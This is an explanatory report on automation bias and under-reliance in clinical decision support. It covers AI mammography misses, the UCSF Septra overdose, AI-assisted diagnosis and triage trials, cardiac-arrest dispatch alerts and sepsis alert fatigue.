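Current systems still leave some cancers unmarked. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, are among the hardest to find. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 such cancers and compared them with the output of an AI model. The model marked the right place in 16 (35%) and the wrong place in 11 (24%). The other 19 presumably had risk scores too low for their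 marks to be included in the comparison.

Like the incorrect support in the prescribing experiment, the 11 misplaced marks raised a false alarm in one place and gave no warning about the real danger. They show how often the model could mislead a radiologist who used it, but not how often that would happen.

Radiologists also miss cancers without AI. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the AI missed eight of 95 cancers, while 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. This comparison is unfair to the humans, because several of them read each case and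 a single miss counted. Even so, the AI caught all seven cancers that appeared as an asymmetry or an area of increased density, and human readers missed four of those.

The way a screening programme uses the software matters in practice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) summarizes two trials that used it very differently. In MASAI, the first randomized trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and all others to one, and the radiologists could see its output. A low score therefore reduced human checking by design, whether or not it also affected the remaining radiologist's attention. The programme still found more cancers than screening without AI, with less work for radiologists and a stable rate of false positives. The higher total is good for patients, but it could hide additional misses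 among the mammograms that the software scored as low risk.

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than two radiologists alone. Because the radiologists never saw a low score, the AI could flag cancers they had missed without making them less careful about a particular image.

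### The San Francisco overdose

Omission errors and ignored warnings can occur in the same case. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described one such case at his own hospital in the book *The Digital Doctor*. The opening of his account appears in HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). It describes a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who was in the hospital for a routine colonoscopy in July 2013. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) explains that he was due to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. The hospital gave him about 39 times that amount.

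The mistake began in one field of the electronic ordering program. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), staff saw that the numbers were right but missed that the variable used to calculate the dose was wrong. This type of error can cause a huge overdose, for example if a program takes a figure meant as the total dose and multiplies it by the patient's weight in kilograms.

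The software flagged the dose as excessive, but both the physician and the pharmacist overrode the alert. These were cases of under-reliance, not omission errors, since the system did raise an alarm. One reason was alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because so many are pointless. The program raised an alert even when a doctor ordered Tylenol every four hours for a child with a fever, according to the opening of Wachter's chapter *The Doctor*.

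The approved order then went to a pill-packing robot. In the hospital's smaller satellite pharmacy, which Wachter visited for the chapter *The Robot*, a technician still read each label and gathered the pills by hand. The writer Nicholas Carr argued on the blog Rough Type that a person filling this order would almost certainly have noticed the error. That seems likely, but noticing it might not have been enough, as the next step shows.

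GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts that 39 pills seemed like a lot to the nurse. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and decided not to. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the computer showed that 39 was the intended dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then put the pills in a cup and gave them to him. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter says the scan "was enough for her to go ahead".

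The scan compared the pills with the order, and the order contained the mistake, so a match was guaranteed. The scan could have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it did not check whether 39 pills was a sensible dose, which was the one thing the nurse doubted. The match still felt like a second opinion. This part of the case comes closest to an omission error, because she had found the problem herself and let it go when the computer showed no warning.

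Just after midnight the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. He later had a seizure, and an emergency team came to his room. He survived.

The Hospitalist attributes the overdose to essentially everyone trusting the electronic record. That describes the nurse better than the physician and the pharmacist, who dismissed the record's warnings. They may well have trusted the order on the screen while distrusting the warnings about it. Automation bias was only part of the cause. *The downsides of automating health care*, by a physician who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015), lists a complicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy, the hospital's culture and a nurse working away from her usual ward. The overdose could have been prevented if any of these had been different, or if a head nurse had had a minute to spare.

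## Bias or reasonable trust in an accurate source

A person who follows a computer's wrong advice has not necessarily reasoned badly. If the computer is usually right, following it may be the best policy available, even though it sometimes leads to an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of the error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Overlooking the signs is a lapse, but people may be right to think the system's judgement is better.

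### The Zwaan critique

In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors in a language model's recommendations lowered doctors' scores. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, dispute that this showed automation bias. They argue that wrong information harms a doctor's reasoning whatever its source, including a colleague who suggests a wrong diagnosis. A mistaken laboratory report would have the same effect. They conclude that the trial did not isolate an effect of automation.

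That conclusion follows from the trial's design, because both groups received advice from the same model and neither received the same errors from a human. Whether the doctors showed automation bias depends on how the term is defined. If it means trusting a machine more than an equally reliable person, the trial did not test for it. Mosier and Skitka defined it as letting a computer's output replace one's own search for evidence. Showing that does not require a comparison with human advice, but it does require evidence that the doctors skipped their own checking, which their scores do not provide.

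A further complication is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a figure or answer they have already seen. It can happen without any special trust in machines or any reduction in checking. A pathologist can study a slide as closely as ever and still give an estimate nearer to the number on the screen.

### The same advice under different labels

Researchers can test the first premise by giving people identical advice and changing only its stated source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The physicians were much less accurate when the advice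 was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label, but they still relied on it.

About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and about 28% got both of those cases wrong. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. Each physician received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label. Like the mammography experiment, it had no unaided group.

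Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, repeated the experiment with correct advice only. Physicians did slightly better when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, by about 3% among radiologists and 4% among the others. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis across all physicians but not within either group. Physicians may have given advice with the AI label a little more weight, which helps when the advice is right and would presumably hurt when it is wrong.

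Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. For most matches, participants also saw a figure that the researchers had deliberately set too high or too low and attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The high and low figures differed by about 15 percentage points, and participants' estimates after seeing them differed by 4.75 points, roughly a third as much. The gap in estimates was about 5.4 points with the AI label and 4.1 with the expert label, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.16). The figures influenced even participants who said that neither source had helped them, whose estimates showed a gap of 2.7 points.

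People tend to say they prefer human advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when its label mentioned AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found a similar preference for advice attributed to a nurse, although it mattered more whether the advice matched people's intuitions. Both findings are based on ratings, and the experiments by Gaube and Wunderlich suggest that ratings are a poor guide to whether people will follow the advice.

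The label experiments support the view that wrong advice misleads people whether it comes from a computer or a person. They changed the label but kept the delivery the same, so they cannot show whether computers deliver wrong advice in a more harmful way. Doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague about it, as Gaube and colleagues point out, whereas software may show its answer first. A doctor can also question a colleague, who may admit to being unsure. Chatbots allow some of this discussion, but a program that marks an image does not. A faulty program can also give the same wrong answer to every doctor who uses it, so a second opinion from a doctor using the same software is less of a safeguard.

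Some evidence suggests that people are swayed more by a computer's advice than by a person's. Rosbach and colleagues found that their pathologists moved further towards the AI's estimates than people in other experiments usually move towards human advice. They attribute this to people seeing algorithms as competent and objective. But the comparison is between different people doing different tasks, and giving a computer more weight is sensible if it is more accurate than a human adviser.

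### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, a system answers them correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first column shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs. The second column is for a system that is right only 60% of the time. The third is for the 90% system when it and the doctor make many of the same mistakes.

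| | System 90% right, independent errors | System 60% right, independent errors | System 90% right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Only the system right | 22.5% | 15% | 18% |
| Only the doctor right | 7.5% | 30% | 3% |
| Both wrong | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that the system is right when they disagree | 75% | 33% | 86% |

In the first column, the doctor and the system disagree in 30% of cases. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.075) = 75%. A doctor with no other information should therefore defer, which raises the doctor's accuracy from 75% to 90%. But deferring also overturns a correct judgement in 7.5% of all cases. An experimenter who measured over-reliance by counting right answers changed to wrong ones would include all of these cases, even though the doctor had followed the best policy available.

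When the doctor and the weaker system disagree, the system is right only one third of the time, and a doctor who always deferred to it would drop from 75% accuracy to 60%. On yes-or-no questions, always deferring helps whenever the system is more accurate overall than the doctor, whether or not their errors are independent. The doctor therefore needs to know how accurate the system is on this kind of case, which is often hard to find out.

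Shared errors make disagreements rarer and strengthen the case for deferring to the better system. They also make agreement less reassuring. When the doctor and the system agree, both are wrong about 4% of the time in the first column and 9% in the third.

A language model can also adopt a doctor's errors after reading the doctor's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 cases that doctors had worked on with an AI system. The system's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had worked independently. A doctor who treats such agreement as an independent second opinion makes much the same mistake as the San Francisco nurse who relied on a barcode scan that could only confirm the order.

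The 75% figure is an average over all disagreements, and a doctor often knows something about the particular case. Before any checking, the odds are 3 to 1 that the system is right. Suppose the doctor opens the patient's file and finds a test result that is six times as likely if the doctor is right as it is if the system is right. The odds become 3 to 6, so the system has a one-in-three chance of being right, and deferring to it would be a mistake.

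If checking always settled the matter, a doctor who checked every disagreement with the system would reach 97.5% accuracy, compared with 90% for one who always deferred to it. The remaining errors would be cases in which both the doctor and the system were wrong. Real checks are less decisive and take time, so whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much harm an error would do.

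### Doctors who gain little from a better system

Doctors can also lose accuracy by giving a good system too little weight. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan have argued that researchers should ask whether doctors perform better with AI than without it. Rodman helped to run an early trial that made this comparison, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

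The physicians with access to GPT-4 would apparently have scored higher by copying its answers. But some of them may never have seen answers that good, so their lower scores are not clear evidence that they relied on it too little. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 for its solo attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Of the 25 physicians with access, 16 had previously used the chatbot less than once a month or never. The score also rewarded listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, so the 16-point gap does not measure the difference in correct diagnoses.

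Later trials found larger benefits. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) reports that physicians with a language model did better on several patient-care tasks than physicians without one. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the physicians with the model also took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

Everett and colleagues reused the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial with 70 clinicians and a customized version of GPT-4. The clinician and the system each assessed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 82% or 85% with the system, depending on whether they or the AI went first, and 75% with ordinary references. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. Among clinicians who answered before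 seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues attribute the newer trial's result to how the system worked with clinicians, since the AI alone did about as well as in the 2024 trial. This explanation is plausible, but clinicians in the newer trial also used AI more often in their everyday lives, and neither trial randomly assigned participants to the old or new design.

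Radiologists have shown a similar problem. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. An AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them by a standard measure, yet access to it did not improve their average performance. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, as expected from the calculation above.

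A review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors cite this review in an essay in the medical journal JAMA, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it is likely to make care worse. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the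 loop", but this is more a position on who should provide care than a response to the figures.

People can trust an automated system too little on average and still show automation bias in particular cases. A doctor, for example, may reject many correct suggestions but accept a wrong one without checking it.

### Separating bias from bad luck

An error made by following automated advice can fairly be called automation bias if evidence against the advice was available and easy to check, and the person ignored it. If there was no such evidence, or finding it would have taken more time or effort than it was worth, the person trusted a good source and was unlucky. A person who examined the evidence and misread it made a different kind of mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a similar definition of automation bias, in which people follow a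 recommendation despite available information that they have not noticed or considered.

The nurse who gave diltiazem instead of Dilantin meets the test, because the correct handwritten entry was in front of her and a call to the pharmacy would have resolved the discrepancy. So do Skitka's students, who obeyed wrong instructions while accurate gauges were on the screen. The Qazi trial is less clear. The doctors had the case descriptions and could consult reference sources, but checking a diagnosis takes effort, and the scores do not show which doctors checked.

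People can use contrary evidence when they have it. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who screened calls about possible child abuse, using the caller's account and the family's records as well as a computer's risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians remained accurate even when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. An experienced physician's own knowledge may serve as the contrary evidence.

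The experiments by Vinas and colleagues are harder to judge. Physicians decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

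The physicians saw the contrary evidence on the screen after every patient, but to use it they had to keep track of dozens of outcomes. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been deferring sensibly, because doctors learn to trust established classifications and these physicians knew nothing else about the invented disease. They argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, yet physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. The AI's labels can explain the gap between those ratings, but not why the physicians thought the drug worked at all. An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public, produced the same pattern without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, so the physicians may have trusted the labels more because they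 were labels than because they came from an AI.

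## Triage and emergency calls: following advice and ignoring it

Emergency staff have little time to check a computer's advice, and they can do as much harm by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice. This is especially clear in triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need treatment, which in hospitals a nurse usually does soon after the patient arrives. Many triage systems have five levels, each with a target time for treatment. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) lists Hong Kong's targets as immediate treatment at level 1 and treatment within 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes at levels 2 to 5.

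Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority. Under the Hong Kong targets, a patient having a heart attack who is put in level 4 instead of level 2 could wait two hours instead of ten minutes. Over-triage means giving a patient too high a priority. It mostly harms other patients, because staff treat a mild case while someone sicker waits.

Suppose a computer wrongly recommends level 4 for the heart attack patient. A nurse who accepts the recommendation without looking at the signs of a heart attack makes a commission error. If the computer correctly recommends level 2 and the nurse changes it to level 4, the error is under-reliance, and the patient waits just as long.

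Nurses make enough triage errors on their own for good advice to be useful. An older study, *Emergency Triage Comparing a Novel Computer Triage Program With Standard Triage*, found that nurses working from memory agreed with an expert panel less than a computer tool did (0.26 versus 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Wong and Wong tested a language model that could look up triage guidelines and past cases. Of 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, the model identified 124 as high-risk, while the nurses who originally saw them identified 117. But those nurses never saw the model's answers, so the study doesn't show how they would have used them.

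### Three emergency departments before and after

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied how nurses in three emergency departments of one US health system responded to advice from an AI triage tool. They compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic analysis of the same data, describes how the tool works. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two risks is high, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation in plain language,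 then decides which level to assign.

After the tool arrived, nurses put far more patients in the two least urgent levels:

| Urgency level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 22,769 visits (27.3%) | 22,721 visits (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 visits (48.8%) | 36,223 visits (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 (least urgent) | 19,934 visits (23.9%) | 32,300 visits (35.4%) |

Departments can often treat patients at levels 4 and 5 quickly in a separate area, while those at level 3 tend to wait longest. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attribute 15.6 minutes of that drop to the tool.

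Moving patients to less urgent levels is an improvement only if they can safely wait. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the original paper at length, reports that nurses also became better at recognizing patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. Patients in the high-urgency group reached critical care more than two hours sooner. If nurses had simply lowered everyone's priority, they would have recognized fewer critically ill patients, so the tool seems to have improved triage.

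The study had no comparison hospitals, however, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. The 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool also fall in opposite halves of the year, when different illnesses are common. The departments started at different times, which reduces this seasonal problem, but they all did so between May 2021 and April 2023, in the later part of the Covid-19 pandemic.

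Visits by patients who stayed to the end of their care also rose by 9.6%, and Levin and colleagues attribute this to shorter stays. In their model of a full department, though, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more patients, so some of the rise probably had another cause. Three of the eight researchers on the economic analysis work for the diagnostics company Danaher. The original study did not establish whether patients ended up healthier.

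Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 patients to AI-supported triage or one of two standard methods. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used scale. That is an extraordinarily large effect for a change in the order in which staff see patients, and the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

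Taylor's team also found that nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than it would have done alone, while nurses who seldom agreed with it always did worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would exactly match the tool, so the nurses who often agreed must have been right more often than wrong when they disagreed, while those who seldom agreed lost accuracy by disagreeing.

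As the researchers point out, the high-agreement nurses may have been more skilled to begin with, and a skilled nurse will often agree with an accurate tool even without being influenced by it. So although the comparison seems to suggest that under-reliance is harmful, it does not show that persuading nurses to agree more would improve their performance. It also combines correct and incorrect recommendations, so it gives no rate of commission errors.

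### When nurses overrule the computer

Some emergency departments have used software that calculates a triage level from fixed rules and lets the nurse change it. Physician's Weekly summarizes a study of 229,744 patients at one hospital that used the Canadian triage scale. Nurses changed 19,566 of the computer's levels (8.5%), usually to more urgent ones.

The nurses' changes improved the sorting. Among patients whose levels had changed, those whom nurses placed in the two least urgent levels had fewer deaths, intensive care consultations and hospital admissions than those the computer had placed there. In the two most urgent levels, these outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' ratings as under the computer's.

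Nurses in Taiwan changed fewer levels, mostly in the other direction. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma*, examined 45,364 injured children at six emergency departments. Nurses changed the computer's level for 1,144 of them (2.5%), making it less urgent in 1,095 cases. Only 29 of the children whose level was changed were admitted, about half the rate among the other children. The changes slightly improved how well the levels predicted admission and emergency surgery.

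The Taiwanese data suggest that the nurses had information the computer lacked. Most of the children whose levels they changed were under three years old, and their median heart rate was 150 beats a minute, compared with 101 among the rest. A nurse can see that a toddler is frightened and crying, but a rule based on heart rate can treat the resulting fast heartbeat as a sign of serious injury.

Both studies assess the changes nurses made to the computer's triage levels. A nurse who wrongly accepts a level leaves no change to assess, so neither study shows that nurses caught most of the computer's mistakes. Agreement in 97.5% of cases could mean that the computer was nearly always right or that nurses rarely questioned it. In Taiwan, nurses also had to record a reason for each change, which may have discouraged some of them from making changes. The triage level can affect later care, so admissions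 are an imperfect check on whether the level was right.

Nurses' judgement also adds less to some predictions than to others. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. More than 500 nurses predicted whether patients would need admission, and adding their predictions to a machine learning model's did not significantly improve its accuracy. Nurses' overrides could still be useful, because a nurse who improves the prediction for one patient in forty will hardly change the average accuracy.

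### Deliberately wrong advice

Little direct evidence shows how emergency staff respond to deliberately wrong triage advice. Hong, Crowder and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies and described the systems' effect on clinical outcomes as poorly defined. Generative AI tended to over-triage, so the wrong advice nurses get in practice may often be too cautious. A nurse who follows such advice protects that patient but delays care for others.

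The experiments closest to emergency department work are the nurses' pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, which used primary care cases, and the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which included emergency physicians. Participants in both often made errors when the advice was wrong, but none of them were working with a full waiting room. Over-reliance in emergency departments is therefore plausible, but these experiments don't measure how common it is.

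### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers have even less information, since they cannot see the patient. When someone's heart has stopped, the dispatcher must recognize it from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019 and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, the software could show an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

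The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 involved a confirmed cardiac arrest that had begun before the ambulance arrived. It detected 85.0% of these arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. To test whether the alerts helped, the researchers randomly divided the flagged calls into two groups and showed dispatchers the alert in only one. The main analysis covered 654 flagged calls in which the patient did have a cardiac arrest.

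Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest with or without the alert, although the software took about 1.4. They also began instructions for chest compressions about equally often, in 65% of calls with the alert and 62% without it.

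Dispatchers seem to have ignored software that was better at recognizing cardiac arrests, and Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame this lack of compliance for the result. But the software also had little room to help. The analysis covered only arrests the software had detected, and dispatchers recognized 90.5% of these without an alert, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10 points, which was more than the alerts could achieve. Dispatchers missed 9.5% of arrests without the alert and 6.9% with it. That improvement would be worthwhile if real, but the trial was too small to tell.

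Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, but when dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

The alerts were even less reliable when they contradicted the dispatcher. The software produced 4,283 false alerts across both groups, including those it did not display. Dispatchers had sent the full cardiac arrest response in nearly two-thirds of these calls anyway, so following the alert would not have changed the response. The other 1,519 false alerts would have led to an unnecessary full response, while the software detected 54 arrests that dispatchers missed. If following the alert would have changed the response in all 54, only about 3% of the alerts that called for a different response were correct.

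A dispatcher who dismissed such an alert was therefore nearly always right, but always obeying might still have been the better policy. Obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognized, or roughly three extra responses a day in a region of 1.8 million people. Ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. The extra responses may be justified, since a person in cardiac arrest will die without quick help. But the ambulance figures may understate the burden, because a full response also included a vehicle staffed by a physician.

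The way the software presented its alerts probably did not help. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that it did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher could not tell whether an alert came from an important phrase or a speech-recognition error. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training. They also call for fewer false alerts, which seems at least as important, since training cannot make an alert more accurate.

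### A later trial in Sweden

A newer trial gave dispatchers an easier decision. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which one ambulance became available while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In a randomly chosen half of them, a tool marked the patient it rated at highest risk. After conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher chose which patient to send the ambulance to. The trial ran from 2021 to 2024 and included 1,245 of these situations.

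The researchers judged each choice by the patients' vital signs, which ambulance crews usually measured on arrival. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have done so 55.7% of the time. The improvement was barely statistically significant (P = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that the random numbers used to fill in missing measurements could affect whether it was significant. They had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the results could go into a doctoral thesis.

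These dispatchers did follow the advice. They chose the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the tool's recommendation and 54.0% when they could not. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers who were assigned to work without the tool repeated the request to get its advice. With the tool, dispatchers took a median of 96 seconds to decide, instead of 202. Their choices were also slightly better, although faster decisions could mean less checking.

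The dispatchers' accuracy was 68.3%, and would have been 72.2% if they had followed the tool every time. The interface showed a red mark when the tool's confidence was high and an orange one when it was low. The tool's choice was correct in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, yet dispatchers followed it about equally often in both (82% and 80%).

Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from high-confidence situations. If dispatchers had followed the red marks and decided for themselves on the orange ones, they would have reached 71.8%, almost as good as following every mark. Displaying a system's confidence therefore does not ensure that people will use that information.

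In the Copenhagen trial, following the advice could mean declaring an emergency that the dispatcher did not believe was happening. In the Swedish trial, every patient was due an ambulance and the tool only helped to choose the order, so a dispatcher with no strong preference had little reason to reject its advice. This may explain the difference in compliance, but the tools, tasks and staff also differed.

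Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found only two randomized trials, one on cardiac arrest and one on low-priority patients. They conclude that the trials showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. Neither trial showed that more patients survived.

### Sepsis warnings and alert fatigue

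The Copenhagen dispatchers received alerts on a small share of their calls, but on hospital wards the same problem can recur throughout a shift. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses, so many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first.

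Both versions of the Epic sepsis model produce many false alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the first version detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions across 227,091 visits and admissions at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would detect 60% of cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital visits and admissions at Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

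| Model and setting | Precision per hospital stay | Precision per score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, four health systems | 7% to 14% | not given here |
| Version 2, four health systems | 13% to 26% | 2% to 4% (sepsis within 4 hours) |
| Version 2, Tufts Medicine | 14.5% | 4% (sepsis within 8 hours) |

The two columns differ because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Counting by stay treats an alert as true if a patient whose score ever crossed the threshold went on to develop sepsis. Counting by score checks each high score separately for whether sepsis followed soon after, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. At Tufts, there were six false alerts for every true one by the first method and 24 by the second. Some of those 24 would have been early warnings about patients who developed sepsis later.

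Sepsis occurred in about 3% of stays in both studies, which makes high precision hard to achieve. Even so, a patient's chance of developing sepsis at Tufts was 14.5% after an alert, compared with 3.3% overall, which is enough to justify a quick look. The warnings could also come early enough to help. When the second version correctly predicted sepsis in the four health systems, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected it.

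Alert fatigue, which played a part in the San Francisco overdose, begins when staff dismiss alerts without a quick look at the patient. A nurse who checks first is using judgement, but one who doesn't will dismiss true alerts along with false ones. In their review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) conclude that frequent false positives erode trust and make clinicians less responsive.

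The precision figures explain why fatigue is likely but do not measure it. At Tufts, the model ran silently, so no clinician saw its alerts. More direct evidence comes from the University of Michigan, which switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, nurses had reported getting too many alerts. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and even accurate alerts can be a burden when staff are overwhelmed.

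Tired staff who dismiss alerts can still rely too much on the model if they take the absence of an alert to mean the patient is safe. At the thresholds in these studies, the second version gave no advance warning in about 40% of sepsis cases. A nurse who waits for an alert before considering sepsis will act late for those patients, which is an omission error.

Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model became much worse at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that seems false, and the silence can then hide a later alert that matters. Tufts used the standard version of the model, while the four health systems had adjusted it to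 their own patients, so the drop might be smaller elsewhere.

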